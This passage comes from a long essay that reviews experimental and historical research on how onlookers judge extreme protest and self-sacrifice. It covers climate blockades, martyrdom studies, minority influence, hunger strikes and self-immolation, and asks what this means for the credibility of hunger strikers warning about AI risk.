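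In the sample as a whole, violence by the white nationalists did not make participants think them less reasonable or support them less. The researchers' explanation is that most people already thought white nationalists extremely unreasonable and strongly opposed them, so their views had little room to worsen. Consistent with this, Republicans in the sample, who had started with less extremely negative views of white nationalists, did support them less after reading that they had been violent.

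If AI warners are like the groups in this experiment, an act that looks unreasonable will do the most damage to a warner people had thought sensible, and little to one they already considered a zealot. The signalling models predict almost the reverse for self-sacrifice, because in them an observer who thinks zealots are rare finds a long fast very convincing. Both results can be right, because beating up an opponent, unlike a hunger strike, gives onlookers a reason to disapprove that has nothing to do with signalling.

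Perceived unreasonableness is the closest these researchers came to measuring judgement, but they found the effect only for violence against other people. The 2020 experiments included nonviolent disruption, but their proposed explanation involves perceived immorality. So neither set of experiments shows that a nonviolent protester seems unreasonable, let alone one who only refuses food. "Unreasonable" can also mean either behaving badly towards opponents or believing things without good grounds, and only the second meaning bears on whether to trust a warning.

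The increase in support for the protesters' opponents may carry over to AI protest more easily. If people can become more sympathetic to white nationalists after reading about an attack on them, they can presumably become more sympathetic to an AI company or its chief executive. The firebombing of Sam Altman's home is the obvious case where this could happen.

### Whether the cause suffers too

Since 2020, researchers have repeated these experiments with climate protests. They have mostly confirmed that people dislike extreme protesters, but they disagree about how the protests affect support for the cause.

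In *The climate activist's dilemma* (*Journal of Environmental Psychology*, 2025), Jarren Nylund, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues varied both the tactic and the target of a protest. They ran one study with 178 Australian psychology students and another with a politically representative sample of 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded a property and sprayed paint on it. The target was either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a place open to the public, such as a shopping centre.

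According to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), participants in both studies saw the disruptive activists as more immoral, felt less connected to them, identified with them less and supported their group less. These results closely match those from 2020. But the researchers found no sign that people turned against the wider climate movement or climate action. In the British study, participants who read about the extreme protest were more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to do something about it, than those who read about the rally.

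This is encouraging for AI warners, because concern about a danger is closer to believing a warning than support for a protest group is. It suggests that people can dislike the messenger and still take the message more seriously. However, Nylund suggests that support for climate action may have held up because so many people already recognise climate change as urgent. Someone who dislikes a climate activist can still rely on climate scientists and years of news coverage. The warning that AI could cause extinction has no comparable scientific consensus behind it, so whether people believe it depends more on what they think of those who deliver it.

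By contrast, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who either read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

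The French experiment is also the most useful for thinking about a turning point, because it compared several levels of extremity. Support fell in proportion to how extreme the action was, with no sign of levelling off. But each level was more extreme because it caused more harm and disruption to other people. Campaigners therefore have reason to expect an office occupation to lose them less support than sabotage would, but a hunger striker cannot use the result to predict whether the thirtieth day will lose more support than the tenth.

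In all of these experiments, participants could say they supported a cause without giving anything up for it. *Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026) measured donations instead. In the experiment, 1,907 people in the UK earned up to £2 each by counting the zeros in grids of ones and zeros. Each person then read a news item about climate activists, who behaved either moderately or radically, and decided how much of the money to give to a climate charity.

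Participants rated the radical activists as less effective than the moderate ones and much less acceptable, at 42 on a 100-point scale compared with 58. But those who had read about radical activists donated almost as much to a climate charity, giving about 20.9 per cent of their earnings compared with about 22.1 per cent among those who had read about moderate ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 percentage points more in the radical group to 3.8 points less. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about four points or more, so reading about radical activists may still have reduced donations slightly. The charity is also a much less controversial cause than the activists themselves.

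Bechtoldt and her colleagues did find an indirect link between radical behaviour and lower donations. Participants who thought the activists less acceptable donated less. In the statistical model, for news items with a neutral tone, radical behaviour went with a fall of 0.61 units in acceptability, and each unit of acceptability went with 2.2 percentage points more in donations. Together, these estimates imply an indirect loss of about 1.4 points. However, participants rated the activists after deciding how much to give, and those who had kept all the money had a motive to find the activists unacceptable.

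The same experiment is relevant to the 2020 researchers' suggestion that disruptive protesters explain themselves, for instance with signs about the urgency of their cause. Bechtoldt and her colleagues asked some participants to write about why the activists had acted and others to write about how. Writing about the reasons made no detectable difference to donations, whether the activists were radical or moderate. An explanation from the activists themselves might work better, but this result is not encouraging.

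According to *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, people who read articles about British protests became more supportive of environmental policies, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 per cent from a baseline of 54 per cent. Their concern about climate change did not measurably change. If support depended mainly on identifying as an environmentalist, it should have fallen too.

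No simple rule explains all of these results. They may differ partly because Nylund's team compared an extreme protest with a moderate one, while the French researchers compared extreme protests with a control condition. The outcomes measured also differ, and people can worry about the climate without wanting a carbon tax. But support for policy rose among the British readers and fell among the French participants, and differences in wording probably don't explain that.

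Findings also conflict on whether the target of a protest matters. Nylund and his colleagues expected people to be more forgiving of a protest against a fossil fuel company than of one against shoppers, but they found no difference. Nylund thinks participants may have seen the company's employees as ordinary people, like the shoppers. But in *The Target of a Protest*, an experiment with 367 people in the UK, participants did judge an extreme protest more harshly when it affected a shopping centre and the general public than when it affected a fossil fuel company and its staff. People may excuse a blockade of an AI company's office if they hold its researchers responsible for the danger, but they probably won't if they see the researchers as employees trying to get to work.

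Robb Willer, who worked on both the 2018 and the 2020 experiments, thinks that protesters against a repressive dictatorship might keep their moral standing because the public sees them as responding to something very immoral. He also notes that civil rights marchers in the 1960s were highly disruptive and still won popular support. As Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* notes, violent repression by the state may turn opinion in favour of even extreme protesters. The experiments leave that out, and in a short news story the authorities usually do nothing memorable in response. AI protesters can't count on repression to win them support, since the companies have mostly ignored them.

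### The attention objection

The researchers in these experiments give every participant a story about a protest to read. In ordinary life, most people never hear about a peaceful rally, while a great many hear about activists who throw soup at a Van Gogh. James Ozden's critique, *Feinberg et al., 2020*, makes this the main objection to the activist's dilemma. He accepts that an extreme protest does less for public support each time somebody sees it, but argues that its overall effect is larger because far more people see it.

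The objection comes down to a multiplication:

total change in support = number of people reached × average change per person

Suppose that a moderate protest reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2 per cent of them, which makes 2,000 new supporters. An extreme protest reaches a million people and wins over only 0.5 per cent. That makes 5,000 new supporters, so Ozden is right. But if the extreme protest instead loses the support of 0.5 per cent, the movement is 5,000 supporters worse off, and all the extra attention has made the damage ten times greater than it would have been with an audience of 100,000. (These numbers are invented.)

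An experiment that compares only the two protests can't distinguish these cases, because the extreme protest would do worse than the moderate one in both, by 1.5 percentage points in the first and 2.5 in the second. Researchers also need a third group who read about no protest. The critique notes that five of the six experiments in 2020 had no such group, but that this may not matter much because campaigners usually choose between moderate and extreme protest, not between protest and nothing. But the argument about reach depends on a comparison with that group, since extra attention helps only if people who see the protest are, on average, at least slightly more supportive than people who saw nothing.

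The French researchers did have a control condition, and support for both the activists and their policies fell below it. If their participants are typical, wider coverage of extreme protest would do more harm. Wider coverage would help if most people responded like the British article readers, whose support for environmental policy rose. Ozden's objection therefore can't justify extreme protest in general, but it does show that a protest hasn't necessarily harmed the cause just because people liked it less than a march.

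Disruptive protests can also help a cause by drawing attention to it. Clara Vandeweerdt found that people generally rank climate change as a more important issue after seeing coverage of such protests (University of Copenhagen, 2025). But she also found a small backlash against the protesters' specific demand. When activists blocked a road to oppose new motorways in Denmark, people who saw the protest became more likely to want the motorways. AI protests could similarly lead more people to think that AI is an important issue but fewer to want a halt to recursive self-improvement.

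How much a campaign gains from press coverage depends on what the coverage is about, since many people may hear about a protest without hearing the argument for it. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* looks at German reporting on Last Generation, a climate group known for blocking roads. The coverage shifted attention from the protesters' concerns to whether their actions were legitimate, and often portrayed those actions as illegitimate. Serious newspapers at least discussed the aims of the school strike movement Fridays for Future.

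Hostile reporting can hurt moderate protesters too, so a campaign that gives up blockades to look respectable still depends on how journalists describe it. Half of the participants in Bechtoldt's experiment read a negative version of the news item, and they rated the activists' behaviour about five points less acceptable than readers of the neutral version did. The difference between radical and moderate activists was smaller in the negative version. Donations were about 2.6 percentage points lower after negative coverage, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

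The damage may fade. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests may worsen people's attitudes towards animals in the short term, but the organisation's other research suggests that the backlash does not last. Most of the experiments measure opinions right after participants read the story, when annoyance is presumably strongest. If awareness of the issue outlasts irritation with the protesters, the experiments make extreme protest look worse than it is, but if both fade together, the campaign has gained little.

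Reach matters in a more limited way for credibility. A little-known warning gains a lot from publicity, because people can't believe a warning they have never heard. But publicity doesn't make listeners more inclined to trust the warner's judgement. Many people had heard of the AI extinction warning before anyone fasted over it, and the remaining problem is whether they believe it.

### From harm to others to harm to oneself

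Members of Stop AI who block office entrances are doing nearly the same thing as the activists who blocked the clinic in the 2020 experiments or occupied the office building in the French one, so it is reasonable to expect that they lose public support too. A hunger striker on a folding chair doesn't block anyone's way or damage anything. Under the definition Feinberg and his colleagues used in 2020, the fast is an extreme protest action only if observers see it as harming or disrupting other people.

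Some observers might consider a hunger strike extreme. Stanford Social Innovation Review says that the researchers looked at protest activity that participants deemed "emotionally or physically harmful", and an employee who walks past a hunger striker every morning could well call that emotionally harmful. An earlier version of the research, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* (2017), used a broader definition that included "highly counter-normative" actions. That definition would cover a hunger strike, since going without food for a month certainly breaks a norm. But the paper's examples were inflammatory rhetoric, blocking traffic and damaging property, all of which affect other people, so its evidence doesn't cover hunger strikes.

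People may therefore not see a fast as immoral in the first place, since it harms other people and restricts their freedom much less than a roadblock does. Some people will still disapprove, perhaps because they think it wrong to harm oneself deliberately or for a father of two to risk his life, or because they see the fast as a threat meant to force a company to act. If few people react in these ways, the fast will lose hardly any support through the route the researchers estimated, even if those who do see it as immoral become much less supportive.

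The chain could also start at a later step, with emotional connection. That connection might weaken because a starving person is upsetting to look at, or strengthen because people feel sorry for someone in pain. In the experiments on disruption, moral disapproval and emotional distance went together, so those experiments don't show what happens when an onlooker pities a protester but can't understand him.

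Identification seems the link most likely to hold for hunger strikes. Few people can picture themselves refusing food for 30 days, though most can picture themselves on a march. A passer-by might admire a hunger striker because the striker is unlike her, and also feel that the movement is for a different sort of person. In the 2020 experiments, weaker identification went with weaker support, and that may be true whatever weakens identification. But the British article readers were an exception, since they felt less like environmentalists and supported environmental policy more. Even if the passer-by supports the movement less, she may still believe its warning.

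A fast could damage credibility more directly by making the striker look unreasonable. An onlooker might think that no sensible person would starve over a forecast, and conclude that the forecast came from someone who isn't sensible. This could happen even if the onlooker saw nothing immoral in the fast and felt no less emotional connection. The experiment on violence doesn't test this reaction.

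These results are also hard to apply because protesters who disrupt more usually risk more. Someone who damages infrastructure is more likely to go to prison than someone who joins a march, so the most disruptive activists in the French experiment were probably also making the largest sacrifice. Support fell, so any credit they earned for courage was too small to make up for the disruption, but they may still have earned some. Participants who read a short description of sabotage may also never have thought about the risk of prison.

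To separate the two, researchers would have to vary harm to others and harm to oneself independently. Participants could read about an AI researcher who gives up nothing, fasts for five days or fasts for 30 days, and who either does or doesn't also block a doorway. They would then say whether the researcher seems sincere, whether the researcher's belief is likely to be well founded, and how likely the danger is. Bechtoldt and her colleagues needed about 950 people on each side of a comparison to detect a difference of four percentage points in donations. If answers about credibility varied as much as donations do, the experiment would need about 5,700 people in total to compare any two of its six conditions with the same precision.

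## Experiments on suffering, martyrdom and commitment

The protesters in the experiments on disruption harmed or inconvenienced other people. Psychologists have also studied people who take on suffering themselves, but much of that research is about the sufferers, such as when they are willing to suffer and how much they will give. There are fewer studies of onlookers, and most of those measure moral admiration, which is closer to believing that someone is sincere than to trusting their judgement.

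### People who expect to suffer themselves

Charities raise a lot of money through marathons, icy swims and sponsored fasts, although donors could just send a cheque. Olivola and Shafir (2011), in *The Martyrdom Effect*, tested whether the hardship itself makes people give more. They asked American students to imagine a fundraiser for victims of the 2004 tsunami. Some students read about a picnic and others about a five-mile run, and all said how much they would donate to take part. The average was $13.88 for the picnic and $23.87 for the run.

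The students were thinking about their own sore legs. None of them watched anyone else suffer or judged whether a sufferer was right, so despite its name, the "martyrdom effect" doesn't show that martyrs persuade other people.

In another of the experiments, 36 students each divided $5 in real money between themselves and a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and split among the group. Half of the students could contribute only if they endured the pain of holding both hands in 10°C water for a minute. They put in $4.17 on average, compared with $3.18 among students who could contribute painlessly.

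The researchers also tested whether people treat a painful method as a sign that others think the cause worthwhile. If so, students facing the cold water should have expected the other players to give more, but their expectations were not measurably higher. This is slight evidence against the idea that suffering increases giving by changing what people infer about a cause. But the students never saw anyone else choose the cold water, and with only 18 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

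One experiment by Olivola and Shafir is the most relevant to a turning point because it varied the amount of suffering. They asked 100 students, five for each distance from 1 to 20 miles, how much they would donate to enter a charity run. Students did not offer more for longer runs. A separate group, asked how much they would need to be paid to run each distance, wanted more for longer ones, so students did understand that 20 miles hurts more than one. Olivola and Shafir concluded that people respond to the presence of pain and not to its amount.

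The correlation between distance and donation was −0.10. With 100 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.10, so donations probably don't rise steeply with distance and may fall a little. If credibility followed the same pattern, someone fasting would gain nearly all of it in the first days. That is only a hypothesis, because the students were deciding how much to donate for their own effort, not judging someone else's claim.

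Suffering also appealed less to students when they could compare it with something easier. When offered a choice between a charity run and a charity picnic for victims of Hurricane Katrina, 68 per cent preferred the picnic. Olivola and Shafir think that pain makes a contribution meaningful only while it seems necessary, and that an easy alternative makes it look pointless or even foolish. Onlookers may apply similar reasoning to a hunger striker. They have more reason to call the fast foolish if they think the striker could have made the same point in an article than if they know that the company has ignored years of articles.

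The cause mattered too. In the last experiment, shoppers at an American mall considered either a 30-hour fast or a picnic. For starving children, they offered $24.99 to join the fast and $12.93 to join the picnic. For a new public park, they offered $8.36 for the fast and $14.73 for the picnic. Fasting is more obviously connected to famine than to AI risk, so an AI hunger striker may have to explain why the protest takes this form. However, the researchers were unsure why the cause mattered, and in a similar study with a run instead of a fast, the advantage of the painful event shrank for a park but did not reverse.

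In *The psychology of martyrdom* (2014), Bélanger, Caouette and colleagues define martyrdom as a psychological readiness to suffer and sacrifice one's life for a cause. They developed a questionnaire to measure this readiness and ran eight studies, with more than 2,900 participants, on how scores relate to altruism, extreme behaviour and suicide terrorism.

The questionnaire could help researchers test the signalling model's assumption that some people would fast whatever the facts, though it doesn't measure what onlookers think of a martyr. People who score very high on readiness would presumably act on weaker evidence than people who score low. Researchers could check this by giving both groups strong or weak evidence of a danger and asking what they would give up to prevent it.

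Readiness to suffer can also have causes unrelated to evidence. Dugas, Bélanger and colleagues argue in *The Quest for Significance Motivates Self-Sacrifice* that people are drawn to self-sacrifice as a way to regain a sense of worth, particularly after losing it. In one of their six studies, experiences that lowered people's self-worth made them readier to sacrifice themselves. Chinchilla and Gomez (2025) studied prison inmates who belonged to street gangs or delinquent bands. Inmates who saw their group as having inner strength and conviction were more willing to make serious sacrifices for it. They were also more likely to think other people failed to recognise how exceptional the group was.

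These findings describe tendencies across groups of people, so a sceptic can't use them to show that a particular hunger striker is only trying to feel important. Even if that is the striker's motive, a person can seek significance by campaigning against a real danger as well as an imaginary one.

### How onlookers judge a sacrifice

Studies fairly consistently find that onlookers think better of people who make sacrifices. In *Morally Motivated?* (2025), Bigman, Gray and Choshen-Hillel report six studies in which 3,931 participants read about someone whose action did or did not involve a personal sacrifice. The examples included views on political policies, risky military decisions and choices about money. Participants judged people who had sacrificed something more favourably because they took the sacrifice as a sign of moral motivation. The sacrifice had no effect on their judgments when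 the motive was clearly immoral.

This supports the claim that making a sacrifice reduces doubts about a person's sincerity. But participants were judging morality, and a person with excellent motives can still support a policy based on a mistake.

Extreme sacrifice can increase admiration instead of causing alarm. *The Martyrdom Effect in Judgment* (2026) describes six experiments in which 4,861 American participants read about a man who acts to save members of his group from an attack. In some versions he voluntarily gives his life, and in others he achieves the same thing and survives. Participants rated both him and his actions more positively when he died, although his death made the outcome worse. They did so even when he belonged to a group they despised and what he did was harmful.

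These results are evidence against a general rule that people recoil from extreme sacrifice. They also suggest that Bigman and colleagues' exception for immoral motives is narrow, perhaps because a man who protects his comrades seems to have a decent motive even if they are detestable.

However, the participants knew from the story that the attack was real, while the dispute about AI is largely over whether the danger is real. Readers may admire a man who dies defending his village from raiders, but they are more likely to pity him and wonder what was wrong with him if nobody else can see any raiders, a case the experiments didn't include.

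### When the sacrifice grows in steps

The experiments on fatal sacrifice compared only two levels, dying and surviving. Johnson (2019), in *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, used three levels of a much milder sacrifice. American participants read about a single donation, such as a woman called Julia giving $20, $200 or $2,000 to a health charity. The money cured blindness in either one child or ten. They rated how praiseworthy the donation was and how good the donor's character was, both from 0 to 10.

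Each tenfold increase in the donation raised praise ratings by about 0.40 points and character ratings by about 0.45. Raising the donation from $20 to $2,000 therefore improved the donor's character rating by less than one point. The number of people the donation helped made no detectable difference to either rating.

Johnson found no turning point, but the experiment was not a good test for one. He fitted a straight line through the three amounts, which gives the overall trend but doesn't show whether the step from $200 to $2,000 added less than the step from $20 to $200. Even the largest amount, $2,000, is a modest sacrifice compared with giving up a block of shares or going a month without food.

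His second experiment gives better evidence that the benefits of sacrifice can level off. It used the same donations, but participants first learned that the donor was already generous. Rob, for example, earned about $31,000 a year and gave away about 30 per cent of it. The size of one further donation had no measurable effect on ratings of the donor's character, and its effect on praise fell to 0.25 points for each tenfold increase in the donation. If judgements of sincerity work the same way, a sacrifice will help an unknown warner most. By 2026 Reichstadter already had a record of fasting and arrest, so people who knew this would have learned less about his sincerity from a further sacrifice.

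Since effectiveness hardly mattered, people may admire a hunger striker just as much if the company ignores the fast, despite the common complaint that hunger strikes don't work. But admiring someone can be very different from trusting their judgement. A participant could have given Julia nine out of ten for character while thinking she had chosen a poor charity, and Johnson didn't ask about her choice.

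The kind of sacrifice may matter as well as the amount. According to *Moral signaling through donations of money and time*, people see giving time as better evidence of good character than giving money, even when the sacrifice is about equal, and they think the person giving time is more emotionally invested in the cause. By that reasoning, someone who spends 30 days on a folding chair might look more devoted than a researcher who gives up shares, even very valuable ones.

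Emotional investment could hurt a warner's credibility, though. Charities benefit when volunteers seem to care deeply, since few people doubt that hungry people need food. But a forecaster who seems to care too much may look biased, as the environmentalist lawyer did in the experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken.

People are also warier of good deeds done in public, a tendency Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) call virtue discounting. Hunger strikers can't avoid this by fasting in private, because a protest has to be public.

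Strikers may underestimate how impressive their sacrifice looks to others. PsyPost's *Heroes tend to downplay their actions* (2020) reports an experiment in which people watched a video of a heroic act. Those who imagined performing the act themselves rated it less positively, and as less of a burden, than those who judged the person in the video. If real strikers think the same way, a striker on day ten may feel that the protest has barely begun, even though onlookers have been convinced of the striker's sincerity for a week.

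### Sacrificing oneself and sacrificing others

Moral philosophers have long discussed a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone acts. In the switch version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man into its path. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015) added the option of sacrificing one's own life.

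In their first study, 122 students in India and the United States rated how much they approved of each action, from 1 to 6. In dilemmas like the footbridge, they gave an average of 3.78 to sacrificing oneself and 3.31 to sacrificing someone else. In dilemmas like the switch, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.87 and 3.98.

In the second study, 422 participants, mostly from Iran, judged a wider range of dilemmas, including some about sacrificing relatives. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated self-sacrifice 0.82, sacrificing a stranger −0.14, and sacrificing a close relative −0.67. If people simply admired large personal losses, they should have rated sacrificing a child or parent highly, because it would be a terrible loss for the person who made the choice. They evidently cared about who was harmed. A reader who thinks mainly of Reichstadter's two children may therefore judge his fast more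 harshly than one who thinks only of him, although the children risked losing their father, not their own lives.

The third study, with 186 people recruited online, tested whether it matters who makes the sacrifice. Participants saw a drawing and read a short description of a footbridge dilemma, either from the actor's point of view or from outside. From the actor's point of view, they rated self-sacrifice at 4.44 and sacrificing someone else at 3.47. From outside, they showed no significant preference for self-sacrifice.

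People who read about a hunger striker are onlookers, and the third study suggests they may not feel the admiration they would feel if they imagined fasting themselves. This seems to conflict with the experiment on heroes, in which outsiders were more admiring. But participants in that experiment rated a single act of heroism, while those in the third study compared dying with killing somebody. Neither result shows whether onlookers think better of a campaigner who fasts than they would if the same campaigner held a placard.

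Sachdeva and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a soldier who jumps on a grenade to save five comrades is a hero, but a healthy soldier who donates all his organs to save them would probably look like an "aberration". If they are right, the point at which a sacrifice stops persuading can't depend only on its size, because both soldiers die and both save the others. People may recognise one kind of death as a sacrifice and not the other. A warner could then lose credibility by giving up fairly little in a bizarre way, or keep it by giving up a lot in a way that people recognise.

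### Commitment in news reports of protest

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters gain influence by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. His signs of commitment included braving bad weather, resisting repression and making conspicuous sacrifices. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested how such displays affect politicians.

Wouters and Walgrave showed 269 elected officials in Belgium a television news item about a protest march concerning asylum seekers. They kept the marchers' demand the same but varied Tilly's four features and the marchers' diversity. According to Pacific Standard's *Political Protests Can Indeed Work*, a small march had about 500 people and a large one more than 5,000. In a united march all the banners carried one message, and in an unworthy one there were broken windows and scuffles with police.

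Numbers and unity changed the politicians' opinions most. Commitment affected how important they thought the issue was. A politician can give an issue higher priority because people obviously care about it, without agreeing with them.

Ordinary citizens seem to respond to somewhat different things. For *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019), Wouters ran similar experiments with members of the public, the second in the United States and about Black Lives Matter. People were more supportive when the demonstrators were diverse, well behaved and united, but commitment did not consistently raise support. In the American experiment, support rose partly because people identified more with the demonstrators. Researchers attribute the loss of support in the activist's dilemma to weaker identification, so the same mechanism can also help a movement.

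These experiments give little reason to expect visible commitment to change minds. Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*, a summary of research and interviews, also lists commitment among the factors with limited evidence. But a short news item about a march can show only mild commitment, and a politician may notice a hunger striker outside parliament even after barely noticing that marchers are determined. Wouters also measured support for demonstrators rather than belief in a prediction.

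The results favour modest sacrifices by many people over a severe sacrifice by one person. Lohmann's model of protest does too, but for a different reason. A lone hunger striker cannot impress people with the size, diversity or unity of a group.

### Consistency, rigidity and psychologization

A lone striker has to persuade people from a minority position, and social psychologists have studied since the 1960s how minorities persuade. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and his colleagues asked groups of six people to name the colour of a series of blue slides. Two people in each group were working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the other four said green about 8 per cent of the time. When the two called only some of the slides green, the others did so about 1 per cent of the time.

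Moscovici attributed a minority's influence to its consistency. People who keep seeing someone disagree with everyone else, apparently without embarrassment, begin to wonder whether that person has noticed something. He also thought minorities gain influence by visibly investing in their position, including through personal sacrifice. A hunger striker shows both consistency and investment every day.

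But consistency can look like rigidity. Gabriel Mugny and Stamos Papastamou studied the difference with written appeals about industrial pollution. The appeals all blamed industry in the same way, but a flexible version might ask for fines, while a rigid one demanded that polluting factories close. Readers generally moved less towards the position of a rigid minority. So a minority seems to persuade best when it keeps its view of the problem steady but leaves some room to negotiate over the remedy.

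This distinction gives a more specific reason why a long fast might backfire. As the days pass, onlookers may come to see the person fasting as unwilling to compromise about anything, rather than as firm about the danger. Callender's list of alternative conditions could reduce that impression by giving Anthropic a choice, but only if onlookers considered some of the conditions reasonable.

Papastamou also studied psychologization, in which readers treat an author's arguments as symptoms of the author's personality. In his experiments, people who had to work out an author's personality from a minority text moved less towards its position than people who concentrated on what it said. This is probably the closest that experiments have come to showing how readers start to see a warner as a zealot, even when the warner's arguments haven't changed.

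Papastamou had to instruct people to think about personality, but a hunger strike may prompt this without instruction, because most people who hear that a man has stopped eating outside an office will wonder what kind of person does that. A signed statement raises that question much less. If this is right, a severe sacrifice could lead onlookers to psychologize even if they weren't hostile to the cause to begin with, though no one appears to have tested this.

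Experts can also encourage people to dismiss a complaint by diagnosing the person who makes it. *From Querulous to Suicidal* is a psychiatric account of people who set themselves on fire in public after feeling that they had suffered an injustice. It describes them as querulous, or persistent in pursuing grievances, and as rationalising their acts while seeming to deny personal problems. It also discusses masochistic and sadistic tendencies. This may be accurate for some of them, and a clinician trying to prevent a death has good reason to look for personal causes. But a person in distress can also have a justified complaint, so a diagnosis doesn't settle whether the complaint is true.

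Minority-influence research has its own limits as evidence about AI warners. Nobody gave up anything to call blue slides green or to write the pollution texts. Some researchers in this field also think minorities change people's views slowly, in private or on related questions, while people keep rejecting them openly. If so, a passer-by who calls a hunger striker a fanatic today might take AI risk more seriously in a month, and studies that measure only immediate reactions would miss the change.

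### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown people a hunger strike or a self-immolation and then measured whether they believed the protester's claim. Nor does anyone seem to have tested how much a person must sacrifice before ordinary people call them a fanatic. The studies that compared several levels of sacrifice used donations and charity runs, and the study that included death compared it only with survival.

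Experimenters could fill the gap with the design for separating harm to oneself from harm to others, leaving out the blocked doorway and adding more lengths of fast. Participants would read an interview with an AI researcher who had given up nothing or had fasted for one, five, 15 or 30 days. Every version would describe the researcher's career and warning in the same words. A baseline group would read nothing about AI and rate only the danger.

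Participants who read an interview would rate sincerity, judgement and the danger, and would also say whether they expect the researcher to change position if new results showed that the danger was small. That last question measures zealotry by its defining trait, unwillingness to change position, whereas asking whether the researcher is "extreme" would pick up surprise at the fast. Half of these participants could also explain in their own words why the researcher acted, which would show whether longer fasts produce more talk of personality and mental health. The other half should skip this task, since thinking about the researcher's motives might itself cause psychologization.

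The experiment would need roughly 400 people per group, or 2,400 for all six, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points in ratings of judgement. This assumes that ratings run from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2 points. A difference of 0.4 points is about the size of Johnson's effect for a tenfold larger donation. If the fall after the peak were only 0.2 points, the experiment would need four times as many people to detect it.

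Researchers would also have to avoid mistaking chance variation for a turning point. Even if all five versions of the interview were equally convincing, one would get the highest average by chance, and unless that was the version with the longest fast, credibility would seem to fall beyond it. A safer method is to find the apparent peak in one sample and then test in a second sample whether longer fasts lower credibility.

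A second version of the experiment could replace the fast with a financial loss, in which the researcher gives up none, a tenth, half or all of their savings. If ratings of the researcher's judgement fell for long fasts but not for large financial losses, people would be reacting to self-starvation rather than to sacrifice in general. The experimenters could also vary what the researcher had tried beforehand, to test whether a fast looks less foolish after the company has ignored other approaches. They could then ask all participants about AI again a month later.

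## The historical record of hunger strikes and self-immolation

Experimenters can only ask people to read about an extreme sacrifice, but the historical record includes many real ones, witnessed by people with a stake in the outcome. These protests were not randomly assigned, however, and scholars have mostly recorded whether protesters got what they demanded rather than whether anyone believed them.

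### Hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004

In *Starving for change*, Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm (2008) studied almost a century of hunger strikes, using reports from the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. They found that the strikes were typically small, brief and relatively successful against the state. Hunger strikes appealed to people with little power and tended to emerge where there were few other political opportunities.

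Ohio University's *The Atlantic Quotes Scanlan on Guantanamo Bay Hunger Strike* (2013) repeats some of Scanlan's figures on hunger strikes, which The Atlantic published that year. Nearly 70 per cent of the strikes took place in prison, and the vast majority targeted governments. About 6 per cent of hunger strikers died. Roughly three-quarters of the strikes ended voluntarily, usually because the strikers had won part of what they wanted, and nearly 76 per cent of strikers got at least something.

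That last figure uses a low bar for success, getting "at least something." Promises also don't always last, so a strike that looks successful on the day it stops may not be. In 2011, 400 prisoners at Pelican Bay, a high-security prison in California, began refusing meals over five demands, including limits on solitary confinement. Prisoners across the state joined them, bringing the total to 7,000. According to The Marshall Project's *Do Prison Strikes Work* (2016), they stopped after three weeks when officials agreed to reconsider some solitary confinement policies, but inmates were on hunger strike again later that year. At Guantánamo Bay, detainees suspended a strike in 2005 after winning an agreement to bring the camp into compliance with the Geneva Conventions. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013), they resumed it a week later because nothing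 had changed.

The figures also come mainly from prisons. A government that holds prisoners is responsible for keeping them alive, and it can often grant what they ask, such as a change to prison rules. A company has no such responsibility for someone who fasts outside its office and could go home at any time. The success rate Scanlan reports is therefore a poor guide to what hunger strikers outside AI companies can expect.

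### Self-immolation since 1963

Biggs, the sociologist who studied suffering as a message, has also counted acts of self-immolation. He defines the term as any public suicide or suicide attempt made for a collective cause and not meant to hurt anyone else. He leaves out hunger strikes because hunger strikers only threaten to die and can negotiate terms for stopping.

In *Dying for a Cause—Alone?*, Biggs reports finding 533 acts of self-immolation between 1963 and 2002. They took place in about three dozen countries, with nearly three-quarters in India, Vietnam and South Korea. He and his assistants searched the New York Times and the London Times for the years before 1977, and newswires such as Associated Press for later years. He thinks the true total was at least 800 and probably no more than 3,000, which would mean the search found between 18 and 67 per cent of the acts.

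Biggs gives no success rate for self-immolation. Movements always combine it with demonstrations, strikes and other tactics, so nobody can say how much of a movement's success is due to one death. He judges that most of the acts had little or no effect and a handful had an enormous one. In *Dying without Killing* (2005), he adds that the response came especially from people who already sympathised.

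Scanlan's hunger strikers usually won something, while most of the people in Biggs's data, who risked or gave their lives, had no effect he could detect. The comparison is rough, because hunger strikers can bargain and the two researchers judged success differently. Still, it counts against the idea that a cause gains in proportion to what its supporters give up.

Deaths of this kind can also lead to more. *Self-Immolation in Context, 1963-2012* (Biggs, 2012) lists 28 waves in which three or more people acted for the same cause, each less than ten days after the last. Biggs concludes that such a protest becomes a model for others when people approve of it. A movement that celebrates a death as proof of its seriousness therefore bears some responsibility for deaths that follow.

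### The protests that nobody remembers

Both datasets depend on what journalists thought worth reporting. Biggs (2005) notes that Turkish officials counted 22 self-immolations in November 1998, while news reports had mentioned six.

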